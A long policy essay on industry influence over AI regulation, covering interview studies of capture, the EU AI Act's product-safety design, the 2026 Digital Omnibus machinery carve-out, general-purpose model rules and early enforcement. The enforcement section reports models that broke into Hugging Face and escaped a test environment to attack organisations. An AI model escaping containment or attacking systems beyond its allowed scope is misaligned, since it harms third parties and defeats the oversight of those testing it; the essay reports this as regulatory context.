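Wei and colleagues conducted 17 interviews in January and February 2024, mostly with Americans in government, research and civil society. They showed each expert a list of ways companies influence policy and asked which mattered most for AI. Experts in 15 interviews named agenda-setting, where companies steer which problems and solutions policymakers discuss. Thirteen named direct advocacy, ten named influence over academics, and nine named control of information. Most feared that regulatory capture would lead to weak rules or none. Only three discussed companies using regulation against competitors.

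Most interviewees did not think industry had already captured American policy on general-purpose AI. Interviewees did describe industry attempts to weaken the AI Act by widening its exemption for open-source models and raising its compute thresholds, but the researchers did not trace how those requests affected the text. The study records informed opinion from early 2024, before the final adoption of the Act and the fight over SB 1047. The researchers did not approach anyone then working for a developer of general-purpose models, and giving interviewees a list of mechanisms probably prompted some of their answers.

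Two years later, for *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) listed 27 mechanisms of regulatory capture and looked for them in 100 news articles. Twenty-five articles came from a collection the researchers had built up while following the subject. The other 75 were Reuters reports from the periods around the final AI Act negotiations and three international AI summits, between October 2023 and March 2025. Two people coded each article, and the team found 249 instances in total.

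That number is less reliable than it looks. Before discussing their answers, the two coders chose identical mechanisms for only 21 of the 100 articles, and for 35 they had none in common. The choice of articles also matters a great deal, since lobbying appeared in 40% of the researchers' own collection and 3% of the Reuters reports. Some of the mechanisms, such as hyping a technology, complaining publicly about unfair rules, and breaking existing copyright or privacy law, don't involve changing a rule.

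The search is a bigger problem for comparing regions. The researchers kept only Reuters headlines containing certain words, such as "regulat", "summit", "Google" or "OpenAI". Every company in the search terms was a technology company, and none was European. The search could find technology companies trying to influence AI rules, but it could easily miss a drug maker or a car maker doing the same. Birhane and colleagues say their results don't show any effect on regulatory outcomes. Both studies are good evidence that companies often try to influence AI rules, and in many ways. Neither compares what companies asked for with what lawmakers then did.

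### The case against a central regulator

Some people cite the theory of capture as a reason not to give a government agency power over AI models. Dean Ball, who later spent five months in the White House as the main staff writer of the American AI Action Plan, makes this argument in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025). He draws on public choice economics, which studies officials as people with their own incentives. Ball accepts that regulated companies often shape their rules, but he worries more about other groups whose income AI threatens, such as teachers, doctors, lawyers, banks and media companies. He argues that a single regulator of general-purpose models would give these groups, which are among the most powerful interest groups in America, one place to press for limits on AI.

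Ball imagined how this might happen in California in *The Political Economy of AI Regulation*, an earlier post on his newsletter Hyperdimensional. The state sets up an agency to prevent catastrophes, none occurs, and its staff have little to do. Meanwhile parents start teaching their children with AI, and the teachers' unions complain to legislators. The agency already regulates the models the parents use, so it rereads the developers' safety paperwork, finds fault with it and perhaps sues. Legislators reward it with more staff and wider powers.

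This reverses the usual claim about America. The economic base would still shape the rules, but older industries would make them too strict for technology companies instead of too lax. To remedy this, Ball proposes that government license competing private bodies to oversee developers. Developers who joined would be protected from lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models.

The story about the teachers is invented, and Ball concedes that the same pressures threaten almost any regulation of any technology. His own example of a profession protecting itself comes from a Nevada Senate bill, which proposed that licensed humans review AI work that competes with theirs, so professions evidently don't need a central regulator to make their case. The private bodies he proposes would also have to resist pressure from the companies they oversee, and Wei and colleagues' interviewees had similar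 worries about auditors. Ball includes safeguards against a race to the bottom, but they rely on government supervision, which could also be captured.

Callander reaches nearly the opposite conclusion from similar premises. He suggests giving an independent agency authority over AI early, because an agency is harder for a growing industry to pressure than a legislature, although he accepts that the industry might capture the agency. A reader who replied to Ball's post worried that, without an agency, politicians would panic after a scandal and pass something worse.

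The likelihood of some capture is also not enough to support Ball's case. Carpenter and Moss distinguish weak capture, where special interests reduce the benefits of regulation but the public is still better off with it, from strong capture, where the public would be better off with no regulation or a complete replacement. They suspect that weak capture is common. Only strong capture would justify having no regulator, and we can't tell from Ball's argument which kind an AI regulator would suffer. According to *Dean Ball on how AI is a huge deal*, he opposed SB 1047 but supports SB 53, so he doesn't oppose every law on frontier models.

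## Why does EU AI law resemble product-safety law?

The AI Act regulates a risky AI system in much the same way as EU law regulates a lift or a toy. The Commission chose this design in its first draft, in April 2021. Parliament and the Council took machinery out of the directly applicable high-risk rules in 2026, after German manufacturers had pressed for the change. This timing suggests that officials inherited the original design from product-safety law, while industry pressure helped bring about the later change.

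### How the EU approves a product

Until the 1980s, European governments tried to agree on detailed technical rules for each type of product, and the negotiations could take years. In 1985 they switched to a method in which the law sets the goals and leaves most of the technical detail to standards bodies. The method now covers products from toys to medical devices.

EU product-safety law for lifts, for example, starts with essential requirements, which state a result (the doors must not crush anyone) but not how to achieve it. The Commission then asks European standards bodies, which are private associations, to write harmonised standards with the technical detail. Companies don't have to follow these standards, but if they do, their products are legally presumed to meet the requirements the standards cover. A company that uses another method has to show that its method is good enough.

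The next step is conformity assessment, in which the maker compiles a technical file and checks the product against the requirements. The maker can do this alone for many products, but more dangerous ones need approval from a notified body, usually a private testing company authorised by a national government. The maker then signs a declaration and puts the CE mark on the product. After that, EU countries can't keep the lift out just because they would have preferred different safety rules, though national authorities can still test products on sale and order dangerous ones off the market.

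### High-risk AI and the two lists

The 2021 proposal applied all of these steps to the AI it called high-risk. Its essential requirements cover risk management, the quality of training data, technical documentation, automatic logs, information for users, human oversight, and accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Harmonised standards, conformity assessment and a CE mark follow, as they do for lifts.

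One of the two ways an AI system can become high-risk is through its use. Annex III of the Act lists areas such as education, employment, credit and policing, and the European Commission's *AI Act* page gives exam scoring and credit scoring as examples. Most companies that sell systems for these uses do their own assessments. Only biometric systems, such as face recognition, may need assessment by a notified body.

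An AI system can also be high-risk because of the product it belongs to. If a lift maker adds an AI camera that stops the doors closing on people, the camera is a safety component of a product that already needs outside approval, so the camera is high-risk. Annex I lists the product laws this rule covers, in two sections that work very differently.

When the Act passed, Section A contained twelve laws on machinery, toys, lifts, radio equipment, medical devices and other products that mostly carry a CE mark. The AI Act's requirements apply directly to high-risk AI in these products, on top of the product's own law. Section B contained eight laws, nearly all on transport, including cars, tractors, aircraft, railways and ships' equipment. The high-risk requirements don't apply directly to AI in these products. The Commission only has to take them into account when it writes detailed rules under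 these laws, and for aviation it must do so "without interfering with existing governance, conformity assessment and enforcement mechanisms".

So the car industry, which spends more on research than any other in Europe, got lighter treatment from the start. This is weak evidence for the economic explanation, because the line between lighter and stricter treatment mostly follows an older legal division. Transport law tends to put the technical detail in the law itself and have specialised authorities approve vehicles and aircraft. Makers of tractors and ships' equipment got the same treatment as car makers, while makers of medical devices did not. Car makers may well have asked for their place in Section B before the first draft, but the older division would explain it even if they hadn't.

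### What companies wanted in 2020

From February to June 2020, about a year before it proposed the law, the Commission consulted the public on a policy paper that set out options. Tallberg's study of business preferences, in the journal *Business and Politics*, uses the responses.

The Commission received 1,216 responses. The researchers removed 460 that didn't identify the sender, 119 from outside the EU and 132 from private citizens, which left 505. Businesses and their associations sent 201 of these, about a quarter of which came from the technology sector. The researchers kept foreign companies with an office in the EU, so the business responses include some from American firms.

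The researchers measured how strict a law each respondent wanted by averaging its answers to six questions, each on a scale from 1 (not important at all) to 5 (very important). The questions covered mandatory requirements on training data, record-keeping, information about a system's purpose, robustness and accuracy, human oversight, and liability and safety. The researchers measured each respondent's worry about harm from AI in the same way, then used a regression to estimate a typical score for each group.

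| Group | Worry about AI | Preferred strictness |
|---|---|---|
| Business | 3.92 | 4.18 |
| Academic and research institutions | 4.39 | 4.54 |
| NGOs and consumer groups | 4.60 | 4.72 |
| Others, including unions and public authorities | 4.57 | 4.76 |

Businesses wanted the laxest rules, but their score of 4.18 still means that the typical company called mandatory requirements important. Technology companies scored 4.06 and other companies 4.22, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. The gap would probably be wider if Europe's manufacturers had wanted a strict law to burden software companies. Businesses scored about 4.1 in the countries with the strongest commercial AI sectors and 4.4 where the sector was weakest, a modest sign that the local economy affects what companies ask for.

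The study doesn't test whether companies influenced the law, and its strictness score doesn't measure which legal form they preferred. But five of the six requirements in its questionnaire reappear as essential requirements in the Act, so the Commission had most of its list before these companies replied. Companies had an earlier chance to shape that list, because some sat on the expert group whose 2019 ethics guidelines the Commission drew on.

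### Who writes the standards

The Commission asked two standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write standards for the AI Act. Their members are national organisations such as Germany's DIN, which send experts to a joint committee on AI. The work is slow and mostly unpaid, which favours companies that can spare staff for it. Large American technology companies can take part through their European offices. Unions and consumer groups can attend but have no vote.

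This gives industry a way to influence the rules without lobbying legislators. The experts who settle how much force a closing lift door may use are making a technical decision, but for a hiring tool they may have to decide how to measure bias and how much of it to tolerate, which is as much a political question as a technical one. The Commission can refuse to recognise a poor standard, and the law's requirements stay binding whatever a standard contains. But most companies will follow the standard, so in practice it determines much of what the law requires of them.

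The standards are also late. The Bertelsmann Stiftung's *Simplifying European AI Regulation* reports slow progress on standards and guidelines, and delays in setting up national authorities in many member states. Without standards, a company has no presumption of conformity and must work out for itself what requirements such as sufficient robustness mean. Companies whose staff help write the standards benefit when delays postpone the law, but the slow process of getting national experts to agree probably explains the delay better than deliberate stalling does.

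### The Digital Omnibus on AI

The European Commission proposed the *Digital Omnibus on AI* on 19 November 2025, as part of a drive to cut red tape and make European companies more competitive. An omnibus is a law that amends several others at once. This one would have amended the AI Act and the EU's aviation safety law, but not the Machinery Regulation, the safety law for machines.

The Digital Omnibus's central proposal was to delay the high-risk rules until the standards were ready. The rules on listed uses would start six months after the Commission decided that enough standards or guidance existed, and the rules on products a year after that decision, according to CADE's *EU’s Digital Omnibus proposes major delay to AI Act high-risk rules*. The delay could not exceed 16 months, as SCL's *European Commission issues much anticipated Digital Omnibus* (2025) explains. Mukherjee and Meijer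 (2025), in *EU to delay 'high risk' AI rules until 2027*, linked the delay to pressure from large technology companies.

Parliament adopted its own version on 26 March 2026, by 569 votes to 45 with 23 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2026). This version replaced the floating start with fixed dates. It also went much further than the Commission on products, moving all twelve laws, including those on medical devices, from Section A to Section B, according to IPN's *EU "Digital Omnibus on AI"*. No product would have faced the AI Act's high-risk requirements directly.

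Most governments disliked this. Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *EU countries maintain diverging views on AI Act interplay with sectoral laws* that Germany and Italy backed Parliament, while many others warned of legal uncertainty and the Commission opposed changing the framework. Talks broke down over this question in late April, according to IAPP's *EU AI Act reform talks stall as key compliance deadline looms*. Brando Benifei, an Italian member who led Parliament's negotiations on AI, warned that a complete shift would split the Act into "twelve separate compliance logics".

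The negotiators reached a deal on 7 May, after nine more hours of talks. Of the twelve laws, they moved only the one on machinery. Parliament approved the deal on 16 June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026). The Council approved it on 29 June, and the law took effect on 27 July, according to ERTICO's *Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force*. That was six days before the first high-risk rules were due to start.

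The final text, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), sets these dates:

| Rule | Old date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses, such as hiring and credit scoring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in products, such as lifts and toys | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| High-risk AI in machinery | 2 August 2027, under the AI Act | 2 August 2028, under the Machinery Regulation |
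| Marking AI-generated content, for systems already on sale | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| Ban on AI that makes sexual images of real people without consent, or child abuse material | None | 2 December 2026 |

The new dates also determine which systems are exempt from the high-risk rules. If a company lawfully sells even one unit before the rules start, it can keep selling the same model without meeting them until it significantly changes the design. A lift maker therefore has until August 2028 to put an AI door camera on the market under the old conditions.

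The omnibus also narrows the term "safety component" to exclude AI that only improves convenience or performance, unless its failure would endanger people. By August 2027 the Commission must identify where the remaining Section A laws already give equal protection, and it can lift the matching AI Act requirements there. Köver (2026), in *EU-Parlament und Rat einigen sich auf gelockerte Pflichten für die Industrie*, reports the worry that this is a back door to further deregulation. The overall level of protection may not fall, which is a fairly strict legal condition, but the Commission will judge whether it has been met.

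Companies and trade bodies complained to Politico that the EU's wider simplification drive was too slow and too complicated, as Stan (2026) reports in *Europe's red-tape bonfire has pleased almost no one*. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, the legal scholar Raposo (2026) calls the changes to the AI Act more cosmetic than real and thinks the EU has only gained time.

### The machinery carve-out

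Machinery makers complained of double regulation. A company selling a robot that uses AI to avoid hitting people would have had to satisfy the Machinery Regulation for the robot and the AI Act for the AI. In a position paper during the final negotiations, the German machinery makers' association, VDMA, insisted that at least the Machinery Regulation should move to Section B, and said it would rather keep the original rules than accept a half-measure. In public it argued that machine safety was "already strictly regulated – including the use of AI", as quoted in PlasticPortal's *VDMA calls on the EU to reduce bureaucracy*.

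Siemens, the German industrial company, also told Politico that the reform had to stop double regulation, according to IAPP. Governments pressed for changes too. In October 2025, Germany sent the Commission a list of requests. heise online's *Federal government wants to massively revise EU AI rules* reports that these included a one-year delay and matching definitions in the AI Act and the Machinery Regulation, and mentions no request to move machinery. In February 2026, ten countries, including Germany, France, Italy, Spain and Poland, asked the EU to clarify how the two laws overlap, according to Digital Watch's *EU faces renewed pressure to ease industrial AI rules*. By April, Chancellor Friedrich Merz had promised at Hannover Messe, the industry's main trade fair, to exempt industrial AI from the rules "where possible", according to Reuters' *Germany’s Merz says industrial AI needs less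 stringent EU regulation* (2026).

The Act already let manufacturers fold the AI checks into their existing risk management and paperwork, and the AI requirements formed part of the product's normal assessment, which weakens the argument about double regulation. In the omnibus, the European Parliament and Council describe the AI Act as complementing the product laws "without duplicating them", because it deals with problems specific to AI, such as bias and unpredictable behaviour. Five recitals later, they justify machinery's move by citing overlaps that the two laws "might" cause. They refer to the "specific nature" of machinery but don't explain how a robot differs from a lift.

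The industry had two better points. First, the Machinery Regulation was written in 2023 with AI in mind. Unlike older product laws, it already requires outside assessment of safety components that use machine learning and change their own behaviour. Second, the standards for the AI Act were late. Under the Act, a manufacturer that would normally assess its own product could do so only if it had applied standards, or official substitutes for them, covering all the AI requirements. With no standards available, some companies would have had to pay for assessment by a notified body, which machinery law didn't require. The delay to 2028 gave the standards bodies time to fix this problem.

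The European Trade Union Confederation gave the unions' reply in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers* (Ståhl and Romani, 2026). Ståhl and Romani imagine a forklift whose AI is meant to brake before a collision but fails to recognise a worker, and the driver only just stops in time. There is no warning, and no record shows whether a sensor, the training data or the AI was at fault. The AI Act would have required testing, logs and human oversight for such a system. Ståhl and Romani see no sound reason to give up these requirements, since the Act already had ways to avoid duplicate paperwork, and they warn that standards can't create a protection that the law doesn't guarantee.

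Their claim that the carve-out leaves a two-year gap in the rules for machinery is weaker. The high-risk rules did not yet apply to any product, and they now start to apply to lifts and toys on the same day as the replacement rules for machinery. The carve-out creates a gap only if the Commission is late or writes weaker rules.

By 2 August 2028 the Commission must add the AI Act's essential requirements to the Machinery Regulation, along with the Act's provisions on quality management, logs, monitoring after sale and the reporting of serious incidents. It has to do this through a delegated act, a kind of secondary law that takes effect unless Parliament or the Council objects within two months. The required additions do not include Article 26 of the AI Act, which covers organisations that use high-risk systems. Unions have more reason to worry about this omission than about the date, because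 Article 26 requires employers to tell workers and their representatives before introducing such a system at work.

VDMA also got only part of what it wanted. It won the move to Section B, and the final text matches its preference for delegated acts over another type of secondary law. But it had opposed new AI safety requirements, and legislators made them a condition of the move. They also left out a sentence VDMA had proposed to narrow the definition of a safety component further. This is close to what Peltzman's version of capture theory predicts, which is that an industry gets part of what it asks for.

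### Habit, treaty or lobbying

The EU's legal powers only partly explain the AI Act's original design. The treaty made a market law likely but did not require one modelled on product safety. The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, is also based on Article 114, but it has no notified bodies or CE marks.

Officials' habit of using the product-safety method explains the law's form better than industry lobbying does. The Commission's first draft used the whole method and divided the product laws along a line that predated the idea of regulating AI. The method was also practical, since many high-risk AI systems would be built into products already subject to it. Lobbying before 2021 can't be ruled out, but companies that answered the 2020 consultation wanted lighter duties than other respondents did, and the Commission still included nearly all the duties. *The politics of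 Artificial Intelligence regulation and governance reform* (2022) gives a more mixed account, in which global competition, the EU's institutions and the preferences of domestic groups all shaped the policy.

Lobbying is the best explanation of the machinery carve-out. The method would have left machinery in Section A, since machines carry the CE mark. Article 114 doesn't explain the carve-out either, because it could equally support including machinery or removing it. The Commission hadn't proposed the change, and most governments resisted the general shift. The result closely matches VDMA's main written demand. It also fits the economic explanation at the level of member states, because Germany and Italy, the two governments that backed Parliament, have the EU's largest machine-building industries.

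The idea that dominant industries shape regulation fits less well for the EU as a whole. Machinery is not one of Europe's top three research sectors, yet its makers won an exemption that medical device makers did not. A chancellor's public support probably influenced this more than research budgets did. The evidence also falls short of Carpenter and Moss's standard for capture, which requires a shift away from the public interest. Nobody can judge whether that has happened until the Commission has written the replacement rules.

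Much of the delay came from the method inherited from product-safety law, because a law built on harmonised standards is hard to start without them. Technology companies, manufacturers and several governments also wanted more time. The delay is poor evidence that the EU was protecting its own manufacturers, because makers of products got 12 extra months while sellers of hiring and credit software, many of them American, got 16.

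## Why does the EU regulate general-purpose models when it has few developers of them?

The product-safety method did not fit models without a fixed purpose, and Europe had hardly any companies that made them. Yet every company that sells a general-purpose model in the EU now has binding duties there. These duties would have little reason to exist if lawmakers only wrote rules to suit the industries they have.

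Stigler's theory can account for the EU's rules on general-purpose models, since it predicts strict rules until Europe has a developer of its own to protect. The drafts of the AI Act offer a fairly good test of the theory, because the rules on these models changed several times between 2021 and 2023 and many of the companies' letters and papers are public. The most detailed comparison of drafts and lobbying is an undergraduate thesis at Peking University by Wang (2025), *The Dynamics of Regulatory Decision-Making for General Purpose AI*. Wang concludes that small European companies had more effect on the rules than large American ones.

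### From exclusion to strict rules

The Commission's 2021 proposal sorted AI systems by intended purpose. A model that can draft a cover letter or a computer virus has no single purpose, so it mostly fell outside the proposal. Later that year the Council, then chaired by Slovenia, made the exclusion explicit.

France chaired the Council in the first half of 2022 and reversed this. Its June 2022 text required general-purpose AI to meet some of the high-risk duties before sale, because it might be put to a high-risk use. ChatGPT came out more than five months later, so its fame can't explain the change.

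| Text | Rules for general-purpose models |
|---|---|
| Commission, April 2021 | None specific to them |
| Council under Slovenia, November 2021 | Outside the law unless they have a covered purpose or form part of a covered system |
| Council under France, June 2022 | Some high-risk duties, unless the provider rules out all high-risk uses |
| Council's negotiating position, December 2022 | Duties remain, but the Commission settles them within 18 months of the law taking effect |
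| Parliament's negotiating position, June 2023 | Separate, strict duties for "foundation models", with no open-source exemption |
| Final deal, December 2023 | Light duties for all, extra duties above a compute threshold, a partial open-source exemption |

American companies lobbied hard against the French text. In June 2022 Google told the Commission that it could accept duties to keep technical files and inform its customers, but not a law that put most of the burden on developers. In July it called several of the high-risk requirements unworkable for general-purpose AI. Trade associations sent a joint letter in September, and the US government circulated a paper in October. Then 23 companies and research bodies, including Microsoft, asked in November for the whole chapter on general-purpose AI to be deleted. The Council kept the chapter but postponed its content. The postponement first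 appeared in a draft in late September, so Google's papers and the September letter could have influenced it, but the October and November appeals could not have.

Parliament moved the other way after ChatGPT's release. Early in 2023 its lead negotiators proposed treating systems that generate text without human supervision as high-risk, and Italy temporarily banned ChatGPT over privacy. The companies lobbied heavily in response. Members of Parliament registered 67 meetings on the Act in March 2023, the most in any month. The American Chamber of Commerce to the EU had seven of them, and Google, Microsoft and OpenAI had four each. In May OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company might leave Europe if it couldn't comply, then took it back two days later.

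Parliament's text of June 2023 was nevertheless the strictest version. Developers of foundation models would have had to test for risks and reduce them, control the quality of their training data, write extensive documentation and disclose their use of copyrighted material. Parliament also removed the French text's exemption for providers that ruled out high-risk uses.

### The reversal in late 2023

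Mistral AI, a Paris start-up, was two months old when the European Parliament voted on the AI Act. Cédric O, its head of public affairs and a shareholder, had been France's digital minister for most of the French presidency of the EU Council. Wang notes that O favoured more regulation of AI as a minister but opposed much of the Act after joining Mistral. By October he was warning that the law could kill the company.

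Mistral and the German developer Aleph Alpha wanted the law to regulate applications and leave the underlying models mostly alone. Mistral met the head of the Commission's digital department in July 2023 and members of Parliament three times in October, and its executives dined with President Emmanuel Macron. Aleph Alpha had twelve meetings with senior members of the German government between June and November, including one with the chancellor. More than 150 European executives, from firms including Siemens Energy, signed a letter in June against Parliament's text.

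On 9 November 2023 France, Germany and Italy told the other governments that they opposed any binding rules for foundation models. Ten days later they repeated this position in a joint paper, which proposed instead that developers follow codes of conduct and publish model cards, short documents describing what a model can do and where it fails.

These three countries hold nearly half the EU's population. Under the Council's voting rules, four governments representing more than 35% of the population can block a law, so they needed only one ally. They also benefited from the tight schedule, because Spain's Council presidency ended in December and Parliament would soon break up for the June 2024 elections.

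The Commission's compromise proposal of 20 November limited the stricter duties to models trained with more than 10^26 operations and replaced Parliament's compulsory assessment of effects on fundamental rights with model cards. In the final three-day session in December, the negotiators lowered the threshold to 10^25, which at the time covered GPT-4 and almost no other model. Parliament's requirement for outside audits was dropped or weakened.

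### Did Mistral do it?

Wang tests three explanations for why the start-ups succeeded. He finds good support for the first, that their home governments gave them access that the Americans lacked. He rejects the second, that they made different arguments, because both groups kept saying that strict rules would hurt European competitiveness. The third is that officials trusted European companies more. He finds this plausible but admits that the evidence is indirect, and that EU limits on public access to documents left gaps in his reconstruction.

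The argument about the governments is convincing. France reversed its position within months of a French developer's rise, and its new demands closely matched what the developer wanted. A country's treaties and traditions don't change that fast. As chair of the Council, France was supposed to broker a deal, so the 2022 text may have overstated how strict France wanted the rules to be, but complete opposition to binding rules was still a large change from that text.

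Wang's comparison with the American companies is weaker. He infers from the small number of publicly recorded meetings that they rarely lobbied national governments, but the public records are poor. The 2022 postponement also came before Mistral existed, after lobbying led largely by American companies.

By autumn 2023, the American companies had mostly stopped asking for no rules and started asking for narrow ones. On 13 October, Microsoft proposed using training compute to separate ordinary foundation models from advanced ones. The compute threshold that entered the negotiations five weeks later may have come from that proposal or from another American source, President Biden's executive order of 30 October, which used the same 10^26 figure as the Commission's first compromise. Corporate Europe Observatory argued in 2024 that the start-ups had in effect worked alongside Big Tech, and in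 February that year Microsoft announced a partnership with Mistral. But the start-ups and Big Tech each had reasons to want a high threshold, which could explain the result without an alliance.

The three governments did not get what they asked for either, since they wanted no binding rules on models and the law contains some. The final deal was much weaker than Parliament's text. But it was more definite than the Council's position a year earlier, which left the content of the duties to the Commission, and probably stricter for the most capable models. Wang describes the outcome as weak regulation, which fits most models much better than the few above the threshold.

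### What developers have to do

All providers of general-purpose models have four main duties under Article 53 of the Act. They must keep technical documentation for the authorities, give companies that build on the model the information they need, have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and publish a summary of the content used for training. These duties do not require providers to test whether a model is dangerous.

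That duty, in Article 55, applies only to the upper tier, for models with systemic risk. A model enters this tier if it has "high-impact capabilities", which the law presumes when training used more than 10^25 operations. This threshold is the total number of operations, though Wang mistakenly describes it as a speed. A cluster of 10,000 chips, each performing 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, would reach that total in about 29 days.

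Meeting the compute threshold only creates a presumption of systemic risk. A provider has to notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting it, or of learning that a model will meet it, and may argue that the model poses no such risk. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, based on criteria such as its benchmark performance and how many businesses use it. So a model that becomes dangerous with less compute can still enter the upper tier, but only if the Commission notices it and acts.

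Providers that release a model under a free and open-source licence, with its weights (the numbers it learned in training) and architecture public, don't have to supply the two kinds of documentation. They still need the copyright policy and the training summary, and the exemption doesn't cover models in the systemic-risk tier. Google asked for an open-source exemption in 2022, French and German AI associations asked for one in 2023, and Mistral and Meta both published model weights at the time. Because so many companies wanted the exemption, it isn't evidence of whose lobbying worked. Their influence was limited, though, since none of them got the exemption for the most capable models.

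### The Code of Practice

The Act's duties are short and do not specify details such as what counts as an adequate evaluation. Harmonised standards supply such details for lifts and toys, but until standards exist for general-purpose models, a code of practice that the Commission published in July 2025 fills this role. A provider can follow the code to show that it complies with the law, or use another method and prove that it is adequate. This is similar to the product safety system that officials already knew, although there is no CE mark.

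The code's safety and security chapter names four systemic risks that providers in the upper tier must always assess:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons,
- cyberattacks,
- loss of control,
- harmful manipulation.

These match the four risks in the coverage test almost exactly. Providers must also look for other systemic risks, set out in advance the levels of risk they will accept, and report to the AI Office on each model. The law began with lifts and hiring software, but by 2025 it also included rules on whether a model might help someone build a biological weapon.

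About 26 companies initially signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, according to Kroet (2025), including Amazon, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Mistral and Aleph Alpha. The European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* now lists 21 signatories, including Anthropic. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused to sign, saying the code restricted innovation, and no Chinese developer is on the list. Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, reported that signatories could expect less scrutiny and smaller fines, and that the US administration accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign.

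Critics think the companies signed because they had helped to soften the text. In April 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl complained that model providers had dedicated workshops with the experts who chaired the drafting, while other participants had much less contact with those experts. Paul Nemitz, a former Commission director, and Amin Oueslati of The Future Society, a nonprofit, wrote in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* (2025) that the Commission had given a few leading American companies private meetings and exclusive access to the latest draft.

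They argue that once some officials treated Big Tech signatures as the measure of success, companies gained bargaining power because they could threaten not to sign unless the code was changed. Meta announced in February 2025, months before the text was final, that it would not sign. Nemitz and Oueslati replied that the Commission should not give in to such threats, since it can make the code generally valid without any signatures.

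The Commission, by contrast, says independent experts wrote the code with the help of nearly 1,000 participants from industry, civil society, universities and governments. It can also point to the Act, which lists model providers first among those the AI Office may invite to draw up a code and gives civil society a supporting role. That answers the charge that providers had no right to a special role, but not the charge that a few of them saw the draft when others couldn't.

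The critics have better evidence that access was unequal than that it had an effect. The most likely effect is the change to large-scale illegal discrimination, a compulsory topic in early drafts that became optional in the third, in March 2025. The late access that Nemitz and Oueslati object to came after this change and so can't explain it, though the workshops might. The leading developers already tested for the four remaining compulsory risks under their own safety policies, which fits the idea that companies influence rules through what they know. But safety researchers, who also took part in the drafting, tend to name the same four.

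Companies have kept a role since the code took effect. *AI model developers see EU launch task force* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and others had joined a group, led by the AI Office, that discusses how to apply the code. *How Brussels reproduces Silicon Valley technosolutionism* (Oleart and Flores Moleón, 2026) compares the code with the Act and the EU's 2019 ethics guidelines, and concludes that the large technology companies have become "co-stewards" of the rules, supplying the risk assessments, the expertise and much of the infrastructure the regulator relies on. CircleID's *Researchers Warn EU AI Rules Are Deepening Reliance on Big Tech* rightly treats this as an interpretation. The AI Office still decides who complies, and its first months of enforcement are better evidence of whether it depends on the companies.

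### Enforcement since August 2026

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August, including additional questions about the upper-tier duties for providers of models with systemic risk. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents model providers, found the office much less accommodating than it had been during the grace period. The office has also opened channels for complaints from the public, whistleblowers and companies that build on the models.

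The first hard case came from the summer's incidents. OpenAI disclosed in July that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and Anthropic said its Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. Benifei, Parliament's negotiator, complained that the EU had learned of the OpenAI breach from a company blog post (Gao, 2026, in the Chinese business outlet Yicai).

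On 11 September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said it was high time for the providers to "get their house in order" and reminded them that the Commission could recall a model. The Commission had never before publicly raised a recall in connection with specific incidents (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). By mid-October it had sent formal requests to both companies. They had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found these insufficient (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*).

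*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises the further questions that followed in November: how many incidents there had been, where the EU was affected, what the companies had changed since, and whether new models were becoming harder to monitor. Bloomberg then reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations, which could open in December or January. As of 6 December, the Commission said it had only asked for information and was assessing the replies, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026).

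The Act is legally difficult to apply here because both incidents happened in testing, and it exempts research. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) presents the case as a test of whether the Act covers models that escape a test environment. The Commission can argue that it does, because Article 55 refers to risks from a model's development as well as from its sale and use. That article would be harder to apply to a model the company had never put on the market.

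Any investigation could also be slow. Rijo (2026), in *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock*, reports that draft procedural rules would give the Commission five years to impose a fine. The clock would restart at each of six kinds of investigative step, up to a limit of ten years. The Future Society and other groups describe a more basic weakness in an open letter, which Uuk also describes. The most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves, and the EU has little capacity to check those declarations. The groups want the Commission to use all its powers, up to fines and removal from the market.

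### Absent industry or real risk?

The argument that Europe regulated these models because foreign companies developed them rests mainly on timing. Strict rules advanced while Europe had almost no developers, Parliament resisted American companies at the height of their lobbying, and governments seriously opposed the rules only once France and Germany had companies to protect. Stigler's theory predicts this pattern, and France's reversal is the clearest example of it in the Act's history.

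But a lack of developers can't be enough to produce such rules. Most countries have no developers, yet outside the EU none of the twenty jurisdictions that Schwab and colleagues studied requires developers to evaluate their models. The EU differed in two ways that have little to do with its industries. Its market is large enough that foreign companies would rather comply than leave, as Altman's two-day threat suggests, and it happened to be halfway through writing an AI law when ChatGPT appeared. Euronews' *Is curtailing AI an illusion for the EU* (2026) reported that some members of Parliament doubt Europe can steer AI when most leading developers are elsewhere.

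Europe's manufacturers buy models and build them into products, so they gain if the law makes developers document and test them. But they didn't ask for this, which counts against the economic explanation that the law was made for their benefit. BusinessEurope, the main employers' federation, objected in 2022 to regulating all general-purpose AI, and the 150 executives who attacked Parliament's text came largely from European industry.

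The other reading is that lawmakers were responding to a risk they saw. In favour of this reading, the French text came before ChatGPT and before the public worried much about chatbots, and the final tier targets capability rather than any product. In the last session, negotiators also cut the threshold from 10^26 to 10^25, against the wishes of the EU's three largest economies. If they had only wanted to reassure voters without affecting any developer, they could have kept 10^26, which no model is known to have reached by then.

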